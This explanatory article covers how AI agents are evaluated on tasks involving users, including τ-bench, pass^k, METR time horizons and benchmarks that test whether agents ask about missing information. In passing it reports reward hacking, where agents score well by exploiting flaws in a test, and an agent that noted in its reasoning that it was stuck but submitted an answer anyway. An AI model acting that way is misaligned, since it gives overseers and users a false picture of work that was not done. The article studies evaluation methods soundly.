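# Evaluating AI systems on tasks done with a person

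## What an interactive evaluation consists of

An interactive evaluation of an AI system is a test in which a user takes part while the work is going on. The user may be a person or a program that plays one, and what the user writes or does affects the result. Most of the well-known tests of AI ability leave the user out. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model receives a report of a software fault, changes the code without help, and passes if the fault is gone and nothing else has broken. A solo benchmark like this states the whole task at the start and gives the model nobody to talk to. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *SWE-Together* that, in practice, programmers reveal what they want bit by bit, add requirements late and correct earlier work. An interactive evaluation includes some of this behaviour in the test.

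### The parts

The system under test is an agent, which is a language model together with the tools and the program loop that let it act over many steps. The loop passes the model's requests to the tools and feeds the results back. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and the surrounding program together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

The user is the person whose goal the agent serves, or a stand-in for that person. The stand-in is usually a user simulator, a language model given a written role to play. Simulators differ from people in ways that can shift the scores. The environment is whatever the agent can inspect or change, such as a booking database or a folder of code. The scoring rule compares what happened with what should have happened. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of a run, from the outcome,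 which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent may write "Your flight has been booked" in the transcript even though the database holds no reservation.

What makes the test interactive is the way its designers divide up the information. In a typical customer-service test the division looks like this:

| Part | Has at the start | Does not have |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The company's rules and a list of tools | The customer's wishes; the correct outcome |
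| User | A goal, preferences and some personal facts | The database; the agent's tool calls |
| Environment | The records, and the code that reads and changes them | The customer's wishes |
| Scoring rule | The correct final state, and any facts the agent must pass on | No access needed to anyone's private reasoning |

The agent must get the missing facts from the user to finish the task, and the user can't get what they want without the agent.

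### Steps and turns

Tests of AI systems take three forms. The simplest poses one question and grades one answer. A multi-step solo benchmark also gives the agent a fixed request, but the agent makes a series of tool calls, using each result to choose the next, before submitting its work. In an interactive evaluation, the agent also exchanges messages with a user, and those messages change its understanding of the task by supplying a missing date, ruling out an option or adding a second request.

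*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) defines a turn as starting with a message from the user and ending when the agent sends a message back. A step is one tool call with its result. A turn can contain any number of steps, so an agent that edits code for six hours on a single instruction has completed only one turn. A task is multi-turn if it has at least two turns.

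Many authors would still call those six hours "multi-turn." *TopoCurate* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, defines a turn as the agent's reasoning, its action and the environment's response, with no user message. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) counts user messages, agent replies and tool calls all as turns. Anthropic's guide also uses "multi-turn" for a coding agent that builds software alone.

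The message format probably explains much of the confusion. A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role, and developers use the same list for tools. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a guide for programmers, says to return a tool's result in a new message with the role "user". A temperature reading from a weather service therefore has the same label as a person's remark, and the log of a run with no person involved looks like a long conversation. Readers have to check whether anything other than a tool wrote the "user" messages before treating a "multi-turn" score as evidence about work with people.

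### A worked case: τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set out a design that many later tests have built on. Its name stands for tool-agent-user. The authors worked at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, and invented two businesses for the test, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools, six of which can change the records, and may take at most 30 actions per task, counting both tool calls and messages.

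In one airline task, a language model plays a customer called Mia Li, using a written instruction that the agent never sees. She wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20, in economy, leaving no earlier than 11 am. She prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop, and she takes the cheapest option if there are several. She has three bags and wants no insurance. She wants to pay with her two travel certificates, but if the airline accepts only one, she will use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card. The model must also give only the information that the agent asks for.

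The agent starts with several pages of airline policy. Under this policy, a customer can use at most one travel certificate per reservation, and the agent must list the details of any change to the database and get an explicit yes before making it. The booking tool enforces some of the airline's rules, but the agent must apply others itself, such as the baggage allowance for each class of member.

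In the run that Yao and colleagues print, the customer first asks for a flight to Seattle. The agent asks for her user ID, then for the date, cabin, passengers and insurance. It looks up her profile, which shows gold membership and two certificates, worth $100 and $250. It finds two direct flights, at 1 am and 6 am, and offers both. The customer then mentions for the first time that she will not leave before 11. The agent searches for one-stop flights and proposes two evening connections through Atlanta. She picks the cheaper one, at $255. When she asks to use both certificates, the agent explains the limit and suggests using $250 from the larger certificate and charging $5 to the card. She agrees, the agent books the flight, and she ends the conversation.

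A program then compares the database with the one that a correct booking would have produced: those two flights, economy, one passenger, three bags, no insurance, $250 and $5. The databases match, so the run passes. The check covers only the final database, so the agent could have worded its messages differently, searched in another order or asked its questions one at a time. Some tasks also require the agent's messages to contain certain facts. In one, a shop customer wants to know how much she would save in each of two ways, and the replies must include both 54.04 and 41.64. Each check is worth 0 or 1, and the score is their product, so a run that fails either check scores 0.

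This rule is fast and needs no human judge, but it doesn't check how the agent reached the result. In the Seattle run, the agent never asked how many bags the customer had. It filled in three, the free allowance for a gold member in economy, and listed that number among the details she approved. The number happened to match her instruction. Yao and colleagues note that an agent that made the right change without first asking for the customer's consent would break the policy and still pass.

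A run can also fail when the simulated customer seems satisfied. In one of the shop tasks, a customer named Mei Patel has mistyped her address and is instructed to have it corrected on all her orders. She has two, but when the agent prompts her, she mentions only the one containing a jigsaw puzzle. The agent corrects the address on that order and in her profile, exchanges the puzzle for an easier one, and she thanks it. The run scores 0 because the second order still has the wrong address. Yao and colleagues count this as the agent's failure, because it had opened both orders and could have checked the second. The simulated customer might share the blame, since she never asked about that order.

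Exact comparison works only if each task has a single correct ending. The designers therefore wrote an instruction, watched an agent attempt it, removed any ambiguity the attempt exposed, and repeated the process. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times with one model and inspected the tasks on which it rarely or never succeeded. Even so, Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Anthropic reports that on a successor test, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the scoring rule marked it as a failure. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes repairs to the original tasks, so scores from before and after the repairs are not directly comparable.

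Later evaluations have kept this arrangement but changed individual parts. *T1-Bench* (2026) uses a simulated customer and an agent with tools across a wider range of services. *ToolTurns* (2026) requires the agent to end each turn by choosing one of two controls, one to deliver a final answer and one to ask the user something, which records the decision to ask. As in τ-bench, the user simulator never sees the tool calls. Chuang and colleagues replace the real database, which is expensive to build, with a language model that tracks what the records would contain. Another model judges the final state, and its verdicts agreed with those of human experts more than 90% of the time. Sierra's *𝜏²-bench* gives tools to the user as well as the agent.

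### Success rate and pass^k

The basic result of such a test is the success rate. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, its success rate on that task is c/n, and the benchmark score is the average of these rates over all tasks.

An average conceals how steady the agent is. A company that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to get the same request right every time, whoever is asking. For this purpose Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed, averaged across tasks. They estimate it for each task as

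C(c,k) / C(n,k),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula lists every possible group of k runs and takes the fraction that contains only successes. Suppose an agent attempts a task four times and succeeds in the first three. Four runs make six pairs. Three of those pairs consist of two successes, and the other three include the failed run, so pass^2 = 3/6 = 0.5. For three runs the estimate is 1/4, and for four it is 0.

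The formula with C(c,k) avoids bias by using each run at most once per group. Squaring the success rate instead gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, but with few runs this method gives too high a result on average, because it in effect pairs a successful run with itself.

Pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. In the example above, pass@2 is 1 because any pair of runs includes a success. Pass@k suits work where someone can try several times and keep the best attempt, such as writing code that a test can check, but it is of little use to a customer with one booking to make.

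Pass^k is calculated for each task and then averaged, so it also reflects how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs. One always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its pass^8 is 50%. The other has a 50% chance of solving any task, so its pass^8 is about 0.4%. Real agents fall in between. The best agent in the 2024 experiments, built on the long since superseded GPT-4o, passed about 61% of its shop runs and had a pass^8 just under 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard for it, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and inconsistent or always unsuccessful on others.

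The repeated runs share the same instruction and starting database, and only the sampled text differs. Yao and colleagues set the agent to vary as little as possible and let the simulated customer vary freely, so their pass^k largely measures whether the agent can handle the same customer wording the same request differently. Mistakes by the simulated customer also lower pass^k.

### What such a test can measure

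An interactive evaluation can measure whether the agent finishes the task, how much time and effort the user spends, and whether the user and agent together do better than either would alone. Success rate and pass^k measure only the first of these.

The user's effort needs to be measured separately from the result. Wu and colleagues point out that two agents can earn the same final score even if one worked from a rough request and the other needed detailed specifications and repeated reminders. In their test of coding agents, they therefore report how much correction the simulated user had to give alongside the score for the finished code. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 real people play the customer in τ-bench and then asked them about effort and efficiency, among other things. Whether an agent passed the benchmark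 was largely unrelated to how good people found the service.

To learn whether a person and an agent do better together, researchers must also run the same tasks, scored the same way, with the person alone and with the agent alone. In τ-bench, the result of this comparison is known in advance because neither can do the task alone. The customer has no access to the booking system, and the agent doesn't know where the customer wants to go. The comparison is informative when the person could have done the job unaided, as a programmer can with most code, and might have done it faster.

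## How time horizons are measured and why they leave the user out

The time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, also measures tasks by how long a programmer would need to do them unaided. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which researchers predict the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. The tasks form a solo benchmark, and the people whose times set the scale also work alone.

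### From a set of tasks to one number

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine-learning research. They took 97 from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven from RE-Bench, whose research problems take eight hours each. They added 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds so the suite could also measure models from before 2023. In a three-second task, the agent picks out the shell script from four file names. In a nine-minute task, it finds and fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

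METR then hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas an ordinary average would be 2.5. For 21 tasks without human times, the researchers estimated the length.

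Each agent then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study. A program scores each attempt, and the researchers convert the score into success or failure. If a task is scored on a scale, the agent has to reach a threshold that represents human performance. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, describes a later procedure with six runs per task. Programs and human reviewers also look for reward hacks, runs where the agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

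Finally, the researchers fit a curve that relates each agent's success to the length of the task:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so P is 50%. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

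Suppose an agent has h = 8 hours and β = 0.6. A one-hour task is three halvings below eight hours, so the agent's chance of success is σ(0.6 × 3) = σ(1.8), or about 86%. To find its 80% horizon, we solve σ(x) = 0.8, which gives x of about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, so the 80% horizon is eight hours halved 2.31 times, or about 1.6 hours.

| Length of task in human time | Predicted success of the invented agent |
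|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |

The real agents of 2025 had a similar gap: their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

METR's chart plots each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that it doubled every 207 days over that period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

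### Where the measure stands

By early 2026 the best agents could do most of the tasks. In January METR (2026) moved to a larger suite and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new horizons fell within the old margins of error. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because the suite had too few long tasks that the model failed. Only 19 software tasks were estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so the data could hardly show where its success rate fell to 50%. In May METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

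On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on public models' ability to do work relevant to AI research. It includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the pace in the original paper. Kwa and colleagues had expected agents to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the newer pace, an agent starting from 40 hours would reach it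 in about seven months.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Training may account for part of the difference. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics by rewarding solutions that a program can check. This is harder to do when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as it does when choosing a research direction.

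### What the number does not mean

In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, described the common misreadings of time horizons in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*. One is to treat the horizon as the time an AI can work unattended, when it measures task difficulty in units of human labour. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon might need only an hour or two for a task that takes a person eight hours. An agent that edits code for six hours without stopping hasn't shown a six-hour horizon, because an expert might have made the same changes in 20 minutes.

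A horizon of X hours also doesn't mean that people can delegate every task shorter than X hours. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are damaging or hard to spot. By the formula, the hypothetical agent with the eight-hour horizon would succeed 98% of the time on tasks of about five minutes. That estimate would be unreliable, because the suite has too few tasks to measure success rates so close to 100%.

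The average also doesn't show which tasks are safe to hand over. METR's example is an agent built on GPT-5 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is the same unevenness that pass^k detects in τ-bench. Users could delegate with confidence if they knew in advance which third a task belonged to, but they can't tell that from its length.

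A longer time horizon may not save a proportional amount of work for people who step in when an agent fails. Kwa expects an agent that needs help half as often to fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention would take longer. Measuring how much faster a person works with an agent would require records of the time they spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, which the time horizon doesn't include.

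Long horizons are also ambiguous. Kwa gives the example of an AI with a three-year horizon, which might be able to replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gave it as much feedback as the person would have had, or might be able to do the job with no feedback at all. Kwa writes that there is no right answer, because METR had no tasks in which the agent exchanges several messages with a person. These are very different abilities, since a manager who meets an employee once a week has about 150 chances over three years to clear up a misunderstanding, change the plan or stop work that is no longer needed.

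The judgment tasks in the November update are more open-ended than the earlier tasks, but they still leave out the user, at least as Newsroom America describes them. METR's researchers score each evaluation after a model has designed it, and the account mentions nobody who answers the model's questions or comments on a draft before then.

Cotra has a different doubt about very long horizons. Most projects that would take one person years are really bundles of shorter tasks, which a team would share out. An hour of debugging one failing test is nearly impossible to split among several people, because each action depends on what the last one revealed, but a month-long software project is easier to divide. On this view, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, with some copies of it managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully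 work, because people on a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that their written plans don't capture, and dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need. That would account for long projects involving many people, but it wouldn't specify how much those people tell the agent.

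### How the design removes the user

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and gives full instructions at the start, so that the test is fair to both the agents and the people who provide the comparison times. If METR rewrote Mia Li's flight booking from τ-bench for its own suite, the instructions would state everything she wants. The agent would still have to search the flights and apply the airline's rules, but it would not have to find out when she is willing to leave, so never asking questions would not lower its score.

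The people who set the comparison times don't know the background either. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. The choice of people has a large effect on the measured times. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a small set of changes to METR's own software and timed two groups of people on the same changes. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. The agents did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A repair that takes a maintainer half an hour could count as a task of two and a half to nine hours when contractors set the time.

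In ordinary work, a conversation can close some of that gap. A maintainer can tell a newcomer why the code has its odd structure or which earlier fix failed. METR's method withholds such help from both the agent and the contractor, so they work on equal terms. The resulting horizon is a reasonable estimate of how an agent compares with an outsider who works alone, but a poor guide to how much time the agent would save the maintainer, who could do the job quickly and would have to spend part of that time explaining it. METR has studied time savings separately, in experiments with software developers.

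With automatic grading, no person is needed even to grade the work. A program can grade a thousand runs overnight by the same standard, but only on what its designers have turned into a test. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when reviewers judge the work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score. Kwa adds that AI companies can train their models on any task with an automatic grade, and do so extensively. To avoid overstating real-world ability, benchmark designers would need to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which is hard.

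### The test of messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues knew that their tasks were tidier than most jobs, and tried to find out how much this mattered. They listed 16 factors that make real work messy, such as limited resources, a novel situation and an environment that changes while the agent is working. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on these factors and compared messier with tidier tasks, controlling for length.

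Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. The researchers found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was levelling off. They also read through 63 failed runs by two models and noticed that agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for relevant information.

The result is good evidence that progress was not confined to the tidiest problems, but it is weaker evidence about work with people. Every task in the comparison came from a suite with no back-and-forth with a person, so even the messiest tasks had no customer who forgot to mention something and no colleague who changed their mind. That kind of messiness could slow an agent down more than a changing environment does, or it could slow it down less, because a person who causes confusion can often clear it up when asked. Finding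 out which is true would require a test that includes the person.

### The case for measuring solo work

Leaving the user out has advantages. The tasks stay the same from one agent to the next, and no simulated customer can spoil a run by failing to follow part of its instructions. METR says that about 1,000 runs should in theory take only a day, although fixing the test system and checking for reward hacks extend an evaluation to at least a week or two. Timing people is the expensive part, but METR can reuse the times for each new model, whereas an evaluation with live users would have to bring people back every time.

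The method also puts very different systems on one scale. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few generations of models, because earlier models fail every task and later models pass every task. The tasks in the original suite ranged from one second to 30 hours, which let Kwa and colleagues compare GPT-2 with a model whose horizon was more than 3,000 times longer. Errors in single measurements matter less over such a wide range. Kwa says the slope of the trend would be much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

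*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, supports this defence of the trend. It reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could change too if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, but the post did not test for this possible bias.

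Other benchmarks also show rapid growth, though not always at the same pace. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they again found exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 70 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for recent acceleration in four measures of ability and found strong evidence of it in three, including METR's 50% horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to a collection of mathematical puzzles and described it as a useful and robust way to summarise the data, but cautioned that the horizons depend on the tasks and on the people who set the comparison times.

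All of these checks concern agents working alone. They make it very likely that agents' ability to finish well-specified tasks has grown exponentially. We could infer that agents have become more helpful to users at the same rate only if the time users spend explaining and checking fell at a matching rate, and the horizon data don't measure that time.

### What a better statistical fit changes

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an agent rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a curve whose slope can vary. The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its length but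 nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for an agent.

Equal distances on METR's chart therefore don't always represent equal progress. A system whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both horizons grew tenfold.

A flexible curve can always follow old data more closely, so Nguyen and Fithian checked whether theirs also predicted new results better. They divided the tasks into five groups, keeping related tasks together, then fitted the curve on four groups and predicted success on the fifth. Both versions of their model did better than an improved version of METR's formula on all 12 measures of accuracy. A large part of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these horizons moved outside METR's confidence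 intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they don't challenge the exponential growth trend. They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, their estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). METR's chart seems to be a good record of how the systems rank and how far apart they are on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

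Predictions about much longer tasks are weaker because the data only cover tasks of up to 30 hours. Beyond that, the relationship between human time and difficulty might flatten again or become steeper, and a straight-line formula would not capture the change. Nguyen and Fithian also assume that METR's tasks are representative of real ones. Their better fit makes the estimate for this suite more accurate, but it can't correct for the absence of a user in the tasks.

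### The contrast with everyday work

Data from inside AI companies give much shorter horizons than benchmark forecasts do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares those forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than those OpenAI found for the same models, and 41 times longer than Google's. For the most advanced models on 1 September 2026, Naam puts the extrapolated 80% horizon at 26.7 hours and OpenAI's internal one at about 12 minutes, a 133-fold difference. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

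Naam's figure of 26.7 hours was not measured by METR but converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Errors in the conversion would carry over into the ratio. A large difference between kinds of work is still plausible. METR's follow-up research found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because the models had trouble making out what was on the screen.

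Naam attributes the gap to task selection, because benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, and much real work is less clear-cut. The gap could also come from missing information. An employee's request often assumes knowledge of earlier conversations, and an agent without access to that knowledge may fail a task it could otherwise do. Naam's comparison changes both the tasks and the setting, so it can't separate these causes or show how much the gap would shrink if the agent asked the right question.

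## Whether an agent asks when information is missing

Researchers can adapt a solo benchmark to measure how much an agent gains by asking the right question. They take a task that agents already complete reliably, remove one requirement or make it vague, and supply a user who knows the missing detail. They then run the altered task with and without the user. If agents fail alone but succeed once they have the answer, the task tests whether they ask for it.

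### Removing a requirement

The difficult step is choosing what to remove, because some details don't matter and agents can work out others from the files in front of them. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, describe a largely automatic method developed at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. A language model reads the full instructions and marks the pieces that could come out. A piece may state the goal, a constraint such as a budget, an input such as which file to use, or context such as who "the team" is. The model rates how badly the task would suffer without each piece (criticality) and how easily an agent could guess it (guessability), both from 0 to 1. It ranks the pieces by

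criticality × (1 − guessability),

so a vital detail that nobody could guess comes first. The program then deletes one or two pieces.

The model's ratings could be wrong, so Pu and colleagues check them by having agents attempt each altered task several times without a user. If every run fails, they call the gap "outcome-critical". If some runs succeed but the results vary, the task is "divergent", and if every run reaches the same correct result, it is "benign". Pu and colleagues also use the trials to find and discard alterations that leave a different but complete request. For example, if the original asks for all users between 18 and 34, deleting the ages leaves a clear request for all users, which no sensible agent would question.

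The finished set has 285 altered tasks from three benchmarks. One hundred of them come from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of the original versions in at least one of three runs (pass@3). It solved 47% with information deleted, and 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions.

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, altered their tasks by hand, spending about six hours on each alteration. The agent works in nine simulated apps modelled on services such as Amazon and Spotify. The 516 tasks call for three types of interaction:

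- **Underspecified goals.** The agent finds several ways to proceed and the instruction doesn't settle which one the user wants. For example, the user asks it to send a friend a workout note, but there are two such notes.
- **Infeasible goals.** The task can't be done as stated. The user wants an announcement forwarded to an email address that doesn't exist, and gives the right address on hearing this.
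- **Goals that require confirmation.** The way forward is clear, but a condition arises under which the user wants to be consulted. In one task, the user is buying things for a brother, and the money he sent doesn't match the total price. When the agent reports this, the user finds out that he forgot to mention an item.

A language model plays the user, with a list of questions and answers that covers exactly the information the designers removed. Before replying, it must identify which entry, if any, the agent's question matches. If there is a match, it gives that answer in natural language. If not, it deflects with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself", so the agent gains nothing by asking about what it could find out with its own tools. Chen and colleagues read 312 of these replies and judged four to be wrong.

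They also tested GPT-5.5 under two other conditions. It completed 78.1% of tasks when it had all the user's knowledge from the start, and 12.8% when the user refused to reveal anything. In the normal setting it scored 41.8%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 48.6%. The normal score is stricter than the other two because the agent must also ask every necessary question, so one that picks the right workout note by luck doesn't pass. GPT-5.5 completed 85.3% of the original tasks, more than the 78.1% it completed with all the user's knowledge, so the alterations also made some tasks harder for reasons unrelated to asking.

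### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

An agent can often spot a gap in a short request before it starts, but in real work many gaps become visible only later. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, is built around these later gaps. It has 150 software tasks and 150 tasks in which the agent turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. Each task contains three to five blockers, which are items the agent can't resolve without asking the user.

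Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, such as a cutoff for "quick" in a question about "quick pit stops." Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request about countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California that includes schools in the south.

An agent might not notice that a request for a school's "overall" rating is ambiguous until it opens the database and finds seven columns with similar labels. To check that agents find the blockers this way, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and a way to ask the user, but no access to the databases. The share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting parts are often in the request itself.

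Reviewers reject any blocker that an experienced developer could guess, such as a retry limit that is nearly always three. The answers appear nowhere in the files. A task qualifies only if the models used for checking pass it no more than 5% of the time without a user, and at least one model passes it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

The agent asks questions through the ask_human() tool. A language model compares each question with the registered blockers and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". It treats vague questions as irrelevant, and if a question covers several blockers, it returns the answer to only one.

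With full information, four leading models of early 2026 passed 75–89% of the tasks. When they had to notice the gaps themselves, they passed 4–24%. All the scores are pass@3, and the database tasks went better than the software tasks:

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
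| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Trinh and colleagues suggest that software tasks are harder because models have learned so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with a plausible one. The terms in a database question are more specific to the business, so a missing definition is easier to notice.

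These pass rates understate how well the agents notice gaps, because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, independently of the others. It finds all four in about 14% of its runs (0.61⁴), and at least once in three runs about 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's actual result on the database tasks. An agent that found 95% of blockers would find all four in 81% of its runs.

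The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% of them addressed a blocker. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

### Ask-F1

Pass rates don't show how many questions an agent needed. An agent could find every blocker by asking about everything, and the user might have done the job faster alone. Trinh and colleagues therefore score the questions too. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

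Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of the blockers. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%. Only four of its questions were relevant, so its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. The ordinary average is 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent can't make up for poor precision with high recall.

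An agent with a higher Ask-F1 isn't always more useful. On the same task, an agent that asks two questions that each resolve a blocker and then stops has 100% precision and 40% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 57%. It will fail because three blockers remain. Another agent resolves all five blockers but also asks ten irrelevant questions. It can finish the task, but its precision is 33% and its Ask-F1 is 50%.

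The formula also leaves out timing. A question scores the same whether the agent asks it before starting or after building three hours of work on a guess. It also scores the same whether the user can answer in one word or needs an afternoon to find out. Every blocker has equal weight, even if one would take a minute to fix later and another would mean starting again. A reworded repeat of an earlier question still counts as relevant by this definition, although it wastes the user's time.

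Grouping questions can lower the score as well. Many people would rather get one message with four questions than four separate ones, but ask_human() would answer only one of the questions. Chen and colleagues allow one message to match several entries on the user's list. They also leave precision out of their main score, because it could penalise an agent for reasonable questions that the designers hadn't anticipated.

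### Training and instructions

Agents can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for what it does. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also earned points equal to the share of blockers it had found. With five blockers, five good questions would earn 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 points, and asking nothing would earn 0. If the model asked fifty questions, of which four found blockers and 46 were irrelevant or repeated, it would score 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6.

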